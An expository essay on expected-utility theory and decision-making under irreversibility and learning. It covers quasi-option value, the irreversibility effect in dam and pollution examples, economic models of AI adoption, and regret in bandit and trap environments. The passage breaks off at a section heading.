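# Expected-value reasoning under learning and irreversibility, and the alternative decision criteria

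## Expected utility, irreversible choice and learning

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when results are uncertain. A person, institution or algorithm following it works out what each option could lead to, judges how likely and how good each result would be, and takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Much of cost-benefit analysis and a school of statistics use some version of this procedure.

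One group of objections to maximising expected utility concerns time. A valley flooded by a dam cannot be recovered if the dam turns out to have been a mistake. The people deciding whether to build it often know less about the valley than they will in ten years, may not have thought of everything the valley could be good for, and may come to care about different things. Some critics conclude that maximising expected utility is the wrong rule for such cases. They would have the decision-maker guard against the worst case, keep regret small, choose an option that does tolerably well under many assumptions, or keep options open. Whether the objections support these alternatives depends on what the theory requires, which is less than people often suppose, and on which calculation the critics have in mind.

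### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 20,000 ducats if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Daniel Bernoulli discussed such a ticket in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports his view that paying 9,000 ducats for it is sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Both men face the same odds and payoffs, but Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has.

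Expected utility is the same sum taken over utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for the chooser:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\, u(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person takes option $a$, and $u(o)$ is its utility. Suppose, for illustration, that utility is the square root of a person's total wealth. A pauper who owns only the ticket has an expected utility of about 71 if he keeps it (half of the square root of 20,000) and about 95 if he sells it for 9,000. He should sell, and with this utility function he should accept any price above 5,000. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he doesn't buy the ticket and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 if he buys it for 9,000, so he should buy. The theory therefore already accounts for much ordinary caution about money through the curvature of the utility function.

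Expected utility depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. Suppose a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. If being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0 and being dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice of zero point and unit does not matter, as with temperature scales.

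### What the representation theorems prove

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known explanation of why anyone should average utilities and where the distances between utilities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their result, which starts from a person's preferences between lotteries, or options with known probabilities. The first two of its four conditions are that the person can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and that her preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity). The third is that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good for her as B (continuity). The fourth, independence, needs more explanation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with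 the higher expected utility.

The continuity axiom lets us measure how far apart outcomes are in utility. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 3/4. Utilities here are numbers chosen so that their probability-weighted averages match the person's preferences. The theorem gives no reason to think that people first feel quantities of satisfaction and then ought to average them. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* rightly criticizes this confusion.

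Under the independence axiom, if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability $p$ and otherwise C must be at least as good as one that yields A with probability $p$ and otherwise C, whatever the common part C is. This axiom makes preferences linear in probabilities, and it is the one people most famously violate. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's 1953 example, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. She first chooses between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. She then chooses between 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and 2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest in either case. Many of the same people now choose the 2,500.

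No utility function, however sharply it bends, fits both choices. The first requires that

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the reverse. All that has changed between the two problems is what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each problem they pay the same under both options. Some defenders of the theory reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, because of the regret, and that a proper description would list it separately. That does remove the conflict. The trouble is that a sufficiently generous describer can remove any conflict this way, and then the theory no longer rules anything out.

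Lotteries with known odds are rare. A mountaineer may have excellent weather statistics and still have to judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. Leonard Savage therefore derived probabilities from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), instead of assuming them. He started with a set of states of the world, a set of outcomes, and a person's preferences over acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. He proved that if these preferences satisfy his axioms, the person ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function over the states and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. The probabilities measure her confidence. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she thinks heads is more likely. Savage's sure-thing principle takes the place of independence. It requires that the choice between two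 acts not depend on states in which both lead to the same outcome.

Both results are conditional. They concern the coherence of preferences, so a person with absurd beliefs and horrible aims can satisfy every axiom. Savage also assumed that the states and outcomes are listed from the start, that each outcome includes everything that matters to its value, and that the person's act does not affect how likely the states are. The last assumption is awkward in ordinary cases. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. She has to use something like her body's susceptibility to smoke. Richard Jeffrey later built a version of the theory without this restriction, but in his version preferences determine the probability function less precisely.

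### Updating, and planning for it

Learning enters through Bayes' rule. A person who becomes certain of some evidence $E$ should replace her old probability for a hypothesis $H$ with her old probability for $H$ on the supposition that $E$ is true:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

To illustrate the rule, suppose a government can turn a wild valley into farmland now, later or never. Farmland yields 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. Left wild, the valley yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it yields 90 if its plants prove medically useful and 0 if they do not, with equal probability. During the first period botanists will survey the valley, and their report will be correct with probability 0.8 whether or not the plants are useful. A favourable report raises the probability of useful plants from 0.5 to 0.8, and an unfavourable one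 lowers it to 0.2. The two reports are equally likely beforehand, so the average of the two later probabilities is still 0.5, and the government has no reason to expect the survey to shift its estimate in one direction rather than the other.

It can still plan to use the result, but a common form of cost-benefit analysis leaves this out. Under the now-or-never rule, a planner accepts a project when its expected net present value is positive and ignores the option to wait. Converting the valley now brings 60, which is 15 more than the average from leaving it wild permanently (45), so the planner converts it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls a decision-maker who reasons this way naive.

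Sequential planning means choosing the first act by working backwards from the best later acts, given what the planner will know by then. If the report is favourable, the wild valley is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 in the second period, more than the 50 from converting it then, so the government keeps it wild. If the report is unfavourable, the wild valley is worth only 18, so the government converts it. Waiting therefore yields the average of 72 and 50, which is 61, compared with 60 from converting at once. If the report is correct 70 per cent of the time, waiting yields 56.5 and the government should convert immediately, so sequential planning does not automatically favour delay.

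De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, writes the general problem in one line:

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{b \in B(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,b,X) \mid Y\big]\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the unknown fact (the worth of the plants) and $Y$ is the signal (the report). After receiving the signal, the decision-maker updates, computes the expected utility of each second act $b$, and chooses the best. Before receiving it, she averages these best results over the signals she might receive, and chooses the first act $a$ that makes the average highest. The maximum over $b$ is inside the average because she chooses $b$ after seeing the signal. A planner who forgot about the survey but remembered that she could convert later would average first and then maximise, so she would value waiting at 50, the larger of 45 and 50. The average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum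 of the averages, and here it is larger by 11. Economists use the term quasi-option value for this gain from being able to use later information, given that one postpones an irreversible choice.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree and cost

The term $B(a)$ represents irreversibility as the set of second acts that remain open after the first. If the government preserves the valley, it can later preserve or convert it, but if it converts the valley first, the set has only one member. Traeger uses this all-or-nothing form to keep the algebra short, but few real choices are so clear-cut. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, mentions "many gradations of irreversibility", such as farmland that can revert to a secondary forest which looks like the lost one but differs from it ecologically. Money can also be irrecoverable, as when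 a firm buys equipment with only one use.

So an irreversible choice is better understood as one after which some earlier options are gone for good or recoverable only at high cost. Suppose the government could restore the converted valley completely for a price. If restoration costs less than 20, converting at once is the better plan, since the government can undo it cheaply after a favourable report. At 22 or more, the government would never pay for restoration, so the conversion is in effect permanent. Whether the conversion counts as irreversible therefore depends on the price of restoration compared with the gain from it, and that gain depends on what the government expects to learn.

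The rule "avoid irreversible choices" may therefore fail to single out an option. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments cannot recover money invested in cutting emissions, but also cannot reverse the effects of warming that occurs while they wait.

### Three things that learning can change

The botanists' report changes a belief about a fact, which is the only kind of change in De Lara's formula. The signal alters the probabilities, while the possible facts, the available acts and the utility function $U$ are the same at both stages.

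Suppose instead that someone realises after ten years that the valley's soil had been holding back floods downstream, which nobody had considered. The planners had given this possibility no probability, not even a low one, because it was not on their list, and Bayes' rule can only shift probability among possibilities already on the list. The usual term for this is unawareness. It is milder when planners suspect that their list has gaps but cannot say what is missing, and more severe when they do not suspect any gaps.

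Or the facts and the list may stay the same while the citizens come to value wilderness more than food. The people who pick the second act are then maximising a different function from the one the planners used to pick the first. Such a change in values differs from learning what one already values. If a woman finds that she enjoys the wild valley more than she predicted, she has learned a fact about herself, and ordinary updating can handle it, but her standards could also shift without her learning any fact. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and an argument that works for changing beliefs may not work for changing values.

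### Where an objection lands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Irreversibility and learning bear on more than one of these challenges. For each objection that invokes them, it matters whether the target is expected utility itself, a simplified calculation that goes by the same name, or the inputs the theory needs.

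A rough test can show whether an objection is to expected-utility theory itself, to a shortcut in applying it, or to the inputs it assumes. The first step is to replace any now-or-never calculation in the alleged counterexample with full sequential planning. If that removes the problem, the objection was to the shortcut. Otherwise, the next step is to stipulate one probability distribution, one utility function and a complete list of outcomes. Someone who still rejects the recommended act, as Allais's subjects do, is rejecting the theory itself, presumably one of its axioms. A different objection is that nobody could have had those inputs. Under deep uncertainty, for example, the evidence may support only a set of probability distributions (a credal set) and no single member of it.

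The alternative decision criteria need the same examination because they also depend on inputs. For example, a planner can prepare for the worst case only if they have thought of it.

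## The value of waiting for information before an irreversible choice

In the valley example, the now-or-never rule favoured conversion by 15, but a planner who took the coming survey into account did slightly better by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work that year on what he called the irreversibility effect, identified conditions under which a planner who ignores the chance to learn may build too early but never too late. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, clarified how the resulting option value differs from the value of information. He also found that some of the conclusions change when the planner can choose any level of development between none and all.

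### Why the now-or-never rule builds too early

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a short proof in *Option Value*. A planner can develop a tract of wild land completely now, or leave it wild and decide again in a second period. She cannot undo development. At first she knows only the first-period benefits of each choice. She learns the second-period benefits between the periods, whether or not she has developed the land.

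If she develops the land now, later news is of no use to her, because she has nothing left to decide. If she leaves it wild, she can still do whatever she would have done without the news, and sometimes she can do better. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of waiting and does not change the value of developing now. It can turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but not the reverse.

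The proof requires that development be permanent, that the news arrive whatever the planner does, and that the choice be all or nothing. Benefits proportional to the area developed also meet the last condition, because the planner then does best by developing all of it or none. The proof does not require her to dislike risk, and the benefits may be measured in money or utility. It doesn't prove that she should wait. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

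Fisher and Hanemann give a numerical example using a perennial wild relative of maize from the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Breeding from the plant might one day make corn cheaper. They supposed that preserving its habitat had a 25 per cent chance of bringing any such benefit, and that developing the land had a 90 per cent chance of bringing some benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, and keeping the choice open was worth $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. She can still develop in the second period and collect the expected future benefits of development, so they are not a reason to develop now. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical. They chose the probabilities themselves,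 and botanists had already found the plant, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence of how large such gains usually are.

### The dam example

Suppose a government is considering a dam with the payoffs in Traeger's second numerical case. Building costs 1. The dam returns 4 if the river is suitable and 0 if it is not, with equal odds, so it nets either +3 or −1. The government can neither remove the dam nor recover the cost. If it waits one period, it will learn whether the river is suitable, but every payoff will come a period later and must be multiplied by a discount factor $b$ below 1.

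Building now is worth 1 on average and never building is worth 0, so under the now-or-never rule the government builds. A government that plans sequentially also considers that, if it waits, it will build and gain 3 after good news and leave the river alone after bad news. Waiting therefore yields 1.5 on average, which is worth $1.5b$ today, so it is better than building now when $b$ exceeds 2/3.

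At $b = 0.9$, waiting is worth 1.35. Most of this has nothing to do with information. A government that postponed the decision and learned nothing would build the dam a period late and collect the same average of 1, worth 0.9 today. Traeger calls this the simple option value, the worth of still being able to build later compared with never building. The rest is the quasi-option value:

$$\underbrace{1.35}_{\text{wait and learn}} \;=\; \underbrace{0.90}_{\text{wait without learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.45}_{\text{quasi-option value}}$$

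The quasi-option value of 0.45 comes entirely from the chance to avoid building a bad dam. Waiting gives the government an even chance of avoiding a loss of 1, one period from now. A larger possible gain would not increase this value, but it would strengthen the case for building immediately. If the good river returned 6 instead of 4, the quasi-option value would still be 0.45, but the government would lose more by delaying and would need a discount factor above 0.8 to justify waiting.

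### Quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value

Economists who study business investment define option value differently. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took the approach known as real options, which treats a firm with an investment opportunity like the holder of a financial option, who may buy something but doesn't have to. Their option value is the most the firm can get when it may invest now, later or never, minus the most it can get when its only choices are now or never. For the dam at $b = 0.9$, this is 1.35 minus 1, or 0.35.

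Fisher argued in 2000 that the two option values were equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2005) found a flaw in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from building the same dam later without learning anything. Here the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the postponement value is 0.9 minus 1, or −0.1, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.35. In Traeger's first case, where the project returns 2 or 0 and breaks even on average, the postponement value is zero, so the two option values are equal.

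The difference matters most when the government is less patient.

| | Any $b$ | $b = 0.9$ | $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait without learning | $b$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wait and learn | $1.5b$ | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Quasi-option value | $0.5b$ | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | $1.5b - 1$, or 0 if that is negative | 0.35 | 0 |

At $b = 0.6$ the government should build at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, but the quasi-option value is still 0.30, because it measures what the news would be worth to a government that had already decided to wait. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that waiting is right. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed Arrow and Fisher's claim that quasi-option value is never negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, showed that he had instead calculated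 the net advantage of preservation over development, which can be negative.

The quasi-option value also differs from the value of information as decision analysts usually define it, which is how much the information improves the best available plan. At $b = 0.6$ the value of information is zero, because the government builds immediately whether or not it expects news.

### The double-counting error

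An analyst who knows that irreversible projects call for an option premium may add one to a calculation that already includes it. At $b = 0.6$, under sequential planning, waiting is worth 0.90, including the quasi-option value of 0.30, and building is worth 1. If the analyst adds the 0.30 again, waiting appears to be worth 1.20 and the government delays a dam it should have built. With this mistake, the government waits whenever $b$ exceeds 1/2, when the correct threshold is 2/3.

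An analyst can also correct too little. Someone who subtracts only the quasi-option value of 0.45 from the now-or-never figure of 1 at $b = 0.9$ will wrongly build, because the calculation still omits the 0.90 from building later. Traeger's rule for correcting a now-or-never calculation therefore uses both amounts, and the project should go ahead only if its net present value exceeds their sum. The right correction depends on what the original calculation left out, and is zero if it left nothing out. Freeman made this point too, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed with him on this, writing that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit of preservation if the analyst has properly accounted for the prospect of learning.

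The government in the dam example compares only expected values. It isn't averse to risk and applies no special principle of caution, yet it waits at $b = 0.9$. If the payoffs are utilities, waiting also maximises expected utility, so the objection that dams get built too early applies to the now-or-never rule and not to expected-utility theory. The result is related to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it well, although here the information isn't free, because the government must delay to get it.

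### When better information calls for less caution

For all-or-nothing choices, the more a planner expects to learn, the more careful she should be in the meantime. This can be wrong for the many decisions that are matters of degree, such as how much to save or how much carbon dioxide to emit.

Larry Epstein gave the central result in 1980. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state it using a function $J(x, \pi)$, the best expected payoff from the second period onwards. It depends on the first-period choice $x$ and on the probabilities $\pi$ that the decision-maker holds after the news. What matters is the slope of $J$ with respect to $x$, which is the later benefit of having done slightly more at the start:

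$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(x,\pi)\ \text{concave in } \pi \;\Rightarrow\; x^{*}_{\text{more informed}} \le x^{*}_{\text{less informed}}$$

If the slope is convex in $\pi$, the inequality reverses.

A more informative report moves the decision-maker's probabilities further from their starting point, in either direction, without changing their average. This wider spread raises the average of a function of those probabilities if the function is convex (curves upwards) and lowers it if the function is concave (curves downwards). Better information can therefore raise or lower the expected benefit of doing more now, depending on which way that benefit curves as the probabilities change.

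The value of having built the dam is linear in the probability of a good river. The value of having waited is convex in that probability, because the government can later choose whichever act is better. The value of having built minus the value of having waited is therefore concave, which is the shape that favours waiting. This shape isn't guaranteed when choices are matters of degree. In Epstein's condition, irreversibility affects the answer only through its influence on $J$.

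The prospect of learning can make someone less cautious, as Epstein showed with the example of a saver. A woman has 100 to spend over three periods and wants to maximize her expected total utility, where spending $c$ in a period gives her utility $-1/c$. Saving is the flexible choice, since she can spend the money later but cannot recover money she has spent. Money she saves in the first period keeps its value until the second. Money she saves in the second is equally likely to shrink to a quarter of its value or to quadruple by the third. She saves 71.1 in the first period if she expects to learn nothing about the return, and slightly less, 70.3, if she will learn the return before making her second decision.

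If her utility is $\sqrt{c}$, the prospect of learning raises her first-period saving from 71.9 to 73.8. Both savers can use the news to divide their money better between the last two periods, which makes them better off in those periods. The first saver wants fairly even spending across periods, so she spends part of the gain now. The second is happy to concentrate her spending, so she saves more to benefit fully from a good return.

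Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found a related condition in 2000, in a paper on the precautionary principle. It compares two properties of a utility function $u$. Absolute risk aversion, $A = -u''/u'$, measures how strongly a person dislikes risk. Absolute prudence, $P = -u'''/u''$, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes her set money aside. For small risks, and for unknown quantities with only two possible values, their model has better information increasing precaution when

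$$P > 2A$$

and reducing it when prudence is less than twice risk aversion. The saver with utility $\sqrt{c}$ has prudence equal to three times her risk aversion, and the saver with $-1/c$ has only one and a half times. With logarithmic utility the ratio is exactly two, and the prospect of news leaves first-period saving unchanged. Among utility functions of this family, higher risk aversion makes the condition harder to satisfy. A very risk-averse planner may thus have reason to take fewer precautions today because she expects the science to improve.

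### Are the exceptions special?

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher defended the irreversibility effect against these results, partly on logical grounds. Gollier and his colleagues had worked out the curvature of the slope of $J$ and then relied on Epstein's theorem to infer what the decision-maker will choose. But Epstein's condition is only sufficient, so the effect may still hold when the condition fails. In 1984, Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont had offered a numerical example to show that a different condition was necessary. Narain and colleagues changed one of the example's utility functions, and the effect returned even though that condition still failed.

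The effect is guaranteed for any kind of news if the slope is concave everywhere. Otherwise, some improvement in information would raise the slope's average and push the decision-maker towards doing more now, so a planner has to examine the particular case.

In their reply, Narain and colleagues also dispute one of Epstein's examples, a firm that buys equipment before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less equipment if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they cannot. Epstein took this as evidence against a general irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce, so neither a large nor a small stock of equipment is flexible in itself. The smaller stock leaves the wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and the larger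 stock does if they cannot. By this measure, the prospect of learning always moves the firm towards flexibility.

The definition isn't arbitrary, since a firm can reasonably care about output, but it makes the effect less useful. A planner told to keep her options open while she learns will want to know which act does that, and under this definition she may have to analyse the whole problem to find out.

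Narain and colleagues accept the saver as an exception. To find the cause, they ran simulations that varied dislike of risk and unwillingness to shift spending over time separately, though the ordinary formula ties them together. Savings could fall with learning when the person was unwilling to shift spending, whether her risk aversion was high or low, but never when she was willing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, also finds that the effect fails in this situation, and that it holds whenever information is worth more to a more flexible decision-maker.

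They consider the exception special because cost-benefit analysis usually just adds up benefits over time, regardless of how evenly they are spread. That is reasonable for a dam whose returns are small compared with national income, but less convincing for climate policy, which may change the consumption of whole societies. Economists who model such policies commonly use utility functions at least as curved as the logarithm, and with these functions the prospect of learning need not increase caution.

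### When both courses are irreversible

Building a dam closes off options because it is permanent, whereas a river left alone can still be dammed later. Pollution is often more complicated because doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, discuss lakes that receive too many nutrients. Algae take over, and even if the pollution stops, the trout may never return because another species has taken their place.

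They derive a correction for planners who have ignored the prospect of learning, equal to the value of later information if the government controls pollution now minus its value if the government does not. In the dam example, information had no value to a government that had already built the dam, so the prospect of learning could only favour waiting. In general, the correction can have either sign. Fisher and Hanemann stress the case for early control, since a government that has controlled pollution can always resume it. But a treatment plant costs money that the government cannot get back, which can make waiting the better choice.

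Suppose a sewage treatment plant costs 10 to build in either period and another 2 to run in the second, with no discounting. There is an even chance that the lake is sensitive. If it is, untreated sewage does permanent damage of 9 in the first period and a further 16 in the second. If the government expects to learn nothing, it builds now, because that costs 12 and waiting has an expected cost of 12.5. The cost of waiting is the expected damage of 4.5 in the first period and 8 in the second, when building would still cost more than the damage it is expected to prevent.

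Suppose scientists will report on the lake's sensitivity between the periods. If the government builds now, it can switch the plant off if the lake is robust, which lowers its expected cost to 11. If it waits, it need not build unless the lake is sensitive, which lowers its expected cost to 10.5. The prospect of the report has made it better to pollute for another period, although some of the damage is permanent.

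If another period of sewage would put the lake beyond rescue, the prospect of learning would favour building the plant early. A government that already had a plant could still save money if the report showed that the lake was robust, but a government without one could do nothing with the report. Applying the irreversibility effect to pollution therefore requires knowing whether the loss of the lake or the sunk cost of the plant restricts later choices more.

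Greenhouse gases present the same conflict on a larger scale. Charles Kolstad, in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), examined both the money sunk in cutting emissions and the gas that stays in the air, and pointed out that past emissions constrain a government's later choices only if it might want to take gas back out of the air. Otherwise it can respond to bad news by emitting less from then on. Alistair and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), showed that the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions now, even though nobody can undo them. Both papers concern only how the prospect of better information should change emissions cuts, and the expected damage may justify large cuts anyway.

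### Learning that comes only from acting

The cases so far assume that information arrives regardless of what the planner does. Freeman's 1984 article also considered land that one can learn about only by developing it, as did Jon Miller and Frank Lad, independently. Fisher and Hanemann conceded in their 1985 reply that needing to develop land to learn about it strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the Californian coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell.

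Fisher and Hanemann thought that cases where only development yields information were less common than cases where information can be gained without it. Uncertainty about development usually concerns the value of what it would destroy, and biologists can study the medicinal uses of a valley's plants without flooding the valley. When only development yields information, they said, the case for waiting depends on how much development it takes to learn something. Freeman had assumed that any amount would resolve all the uncertainty.

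When only building can reveal whether a project works, the best first step may be a tiny pilot or most of the project, depending on how much must be built to get an answer. Suppose the dam project instead consists of many small dams on similar rivers. With $b = 0.9$, building them all now is worth 1, while waiting without building any is worth 0.9 because it brings no information. If building a tenth of the dams settles the question, building that tenth first and then deciding about the rest is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.35, or 1.315. An even smaller trial would be worth more if it gave the same answer. But if the chance of getting an answer equals the fraction of dams built, the government does best to build about 61 per cent of them now, and the whole plan is worth only about 1.07.

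Two economic models of artificial intelligence give different results for how fast society should adopt it, because they differ on how its harms become visible. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns over time whether a new technology has disastrous uses, however many industries adopt it, and some industries cannot abandon it once they have adopted it. The best policy is gradual adoption, even for a risk-neutral planner. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever occur, and half the industries using the technology could not abandon it afterwards, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology grows faster, because faster growth also increases the potential damage. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms come to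 light only through use, which favours faster adoption if society can reverse it. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and possible damage of 4, with a discount factor of 0.9. A planner who cannot learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent, while one who learns from adoption should accept up to about 39 per cent. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner in Gans's model slows down and a pessimistic one may adopt a little in order to learn. The version Gans published in 2025 keeps the main conclusion, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn about misuse. A guest feature in Business and Finance recommends small-scale experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage. That is good advice for harms that a small trial can reveal, but Gans's argument for wide adoption relies on harms, such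 as the effects of misinformation, that may appear only once very many people use the technology.

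## Learning by trial when some mistakes are permanent

When a decision-maker can learn only by acting, she has to weigh the option that looks best now against one that might turn out better. The simplest model is the two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers that pay out at rates the player doesn't fully know. With each pull she earns something and learns about that lever, but not about the other. A player who maximises expected utility explores only when the later gains she expects from the information exceed the reward she gives up to get it.

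### Why an optimal learner may stop too soon

Suppose a player knows that lever A pays 1 on half of all pulls. Lever B pays 1 on either 70 or 30 per cent of pulls, and she thinks the two rates equally likely. Her discount factor is 0.9 per pull. Under sequential planning, she plays B until its failures outnumber its successes by two, then switches to A for good. Even if B is the better lever, she has an 18 per cent chance of ever reaching that limit. If she does, she plays the worse lever forever and never discovers the mistake, because pulling A gives her no information about B.

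Stopping is reasonable given what she knows. When she stops, she gives B a 16 per cent chance of being the better lever. One more pull would lose her 0.14 on average immediately and bring in at most 0.04 in later gains. Someone who knew that B was better could tell her to carry on, but no plan based on what she knows does better on average.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the model to a seller who can learn about demand only by trying prices. He showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may settle on the wrong price for good. Later economists and statisticians extended the result to other kinds of bandit, but it depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, lists the claim as a myth when it is made without that condition, because Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding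 rule for a player who doesn't discount leads to complete learning. Even with discounting, patience helps. In the example, a player with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up on B only when it has failed four more times than it has succeeded, and she abandons a good lever about 3 per cent of the time.

### A trial with no way back

The player who gave up on B could still return to it, but some trials lead to a trap, which is a state that the agent cannot leave and where payoffs stay low.

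Suppose a safe act yields a reward of 0.9 in every period. An untried act yields 0 forever with probability $p$, and 1 forever otherwise. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, the safe act is worth 0.9 and the untried act has an expected value of $1-p$. The agent should therefore try the untried act if $p$ is below 0.1.

Only the act reveals whether it is fatal, so no evidence can correct $p$ beforehand, and the agent learns the answer too late to use it. Two agents with the same evidence and equally good reasoning may therefore choose differently only because they began with different priors, and the one that refuses never learns whether it was right to refuse.

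When the loss is permanent, the agent should try the new act only if $p$ is below 0.1, whatever the discount factor, because the loss lasts as long as the gain. If the agent could return to the safe act after one bad period, the threshold would be about 0.53 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.92 with a discount factor of 0.99. A patient agent should try almost any new act it can reverse, because one bad period matters little against a long future.

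This calculation accounts for everything the agent could later learn and do, so it avoids the fault of the now-or-never rule. Given $p$, expected-utility theory gives a definite answer. The natural complaint that nothing the agent has seen supports one value of $p$ over another is an objection to the inputs.

### Cumulative regret and the Heaven or Hell problem

Learning theorists often do without a prior and ask how badly a learner could do in the least favourable environment. Their usual measure is cumulative regret, the total reward a learner loses over $T$ periods compared with a reference policy, which is normally the best policy for that environment:

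$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{*}_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the learner's reward in period $t$ and $r^{*}_t$ is what the reference policy would have earned then if it had started from the same place as the learner. A learner does well by this measure if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per period shrinks towards zero. Many bandit algorithms achieve sublinear regret, but the discounting player above doesn't, because if B is the better lever she has an 18 per cent chance of eventually losing 0.2 on every pull.

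When there is a trap, regret can grow linearly with the number of periods, however clever the learner is. In the example, refusing a good act adds 0.1 to regret each period, and taking a fatal one adds 0.9. Over 1,000 periods the regret is 100 or 900, and nothing the agent learns later reduces it. Randomizing helps only a little. An agent that tries the act with probability 0.1 has an expected regret of 0.09 per period whether or not the act is fatal, and any other probability makes one of the two cases worse. Choosing the probability this way applies minimax regret, which is itself a decision criterion.

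Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general argument using two environments. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 each time, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A learner cannot tell the environments apart before its first move. If it chooses $a$ first with probability $q$, it loses nearly all the available reward with probability $1-q$ in the first environment and with probability $q$ in the second, so in at least one of them its expected regret over $T$ steps is about $T/2$ or more.

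An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor safely try it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the Heaven or Hell problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee low regret.

### Why guaranteed exploration ends badly

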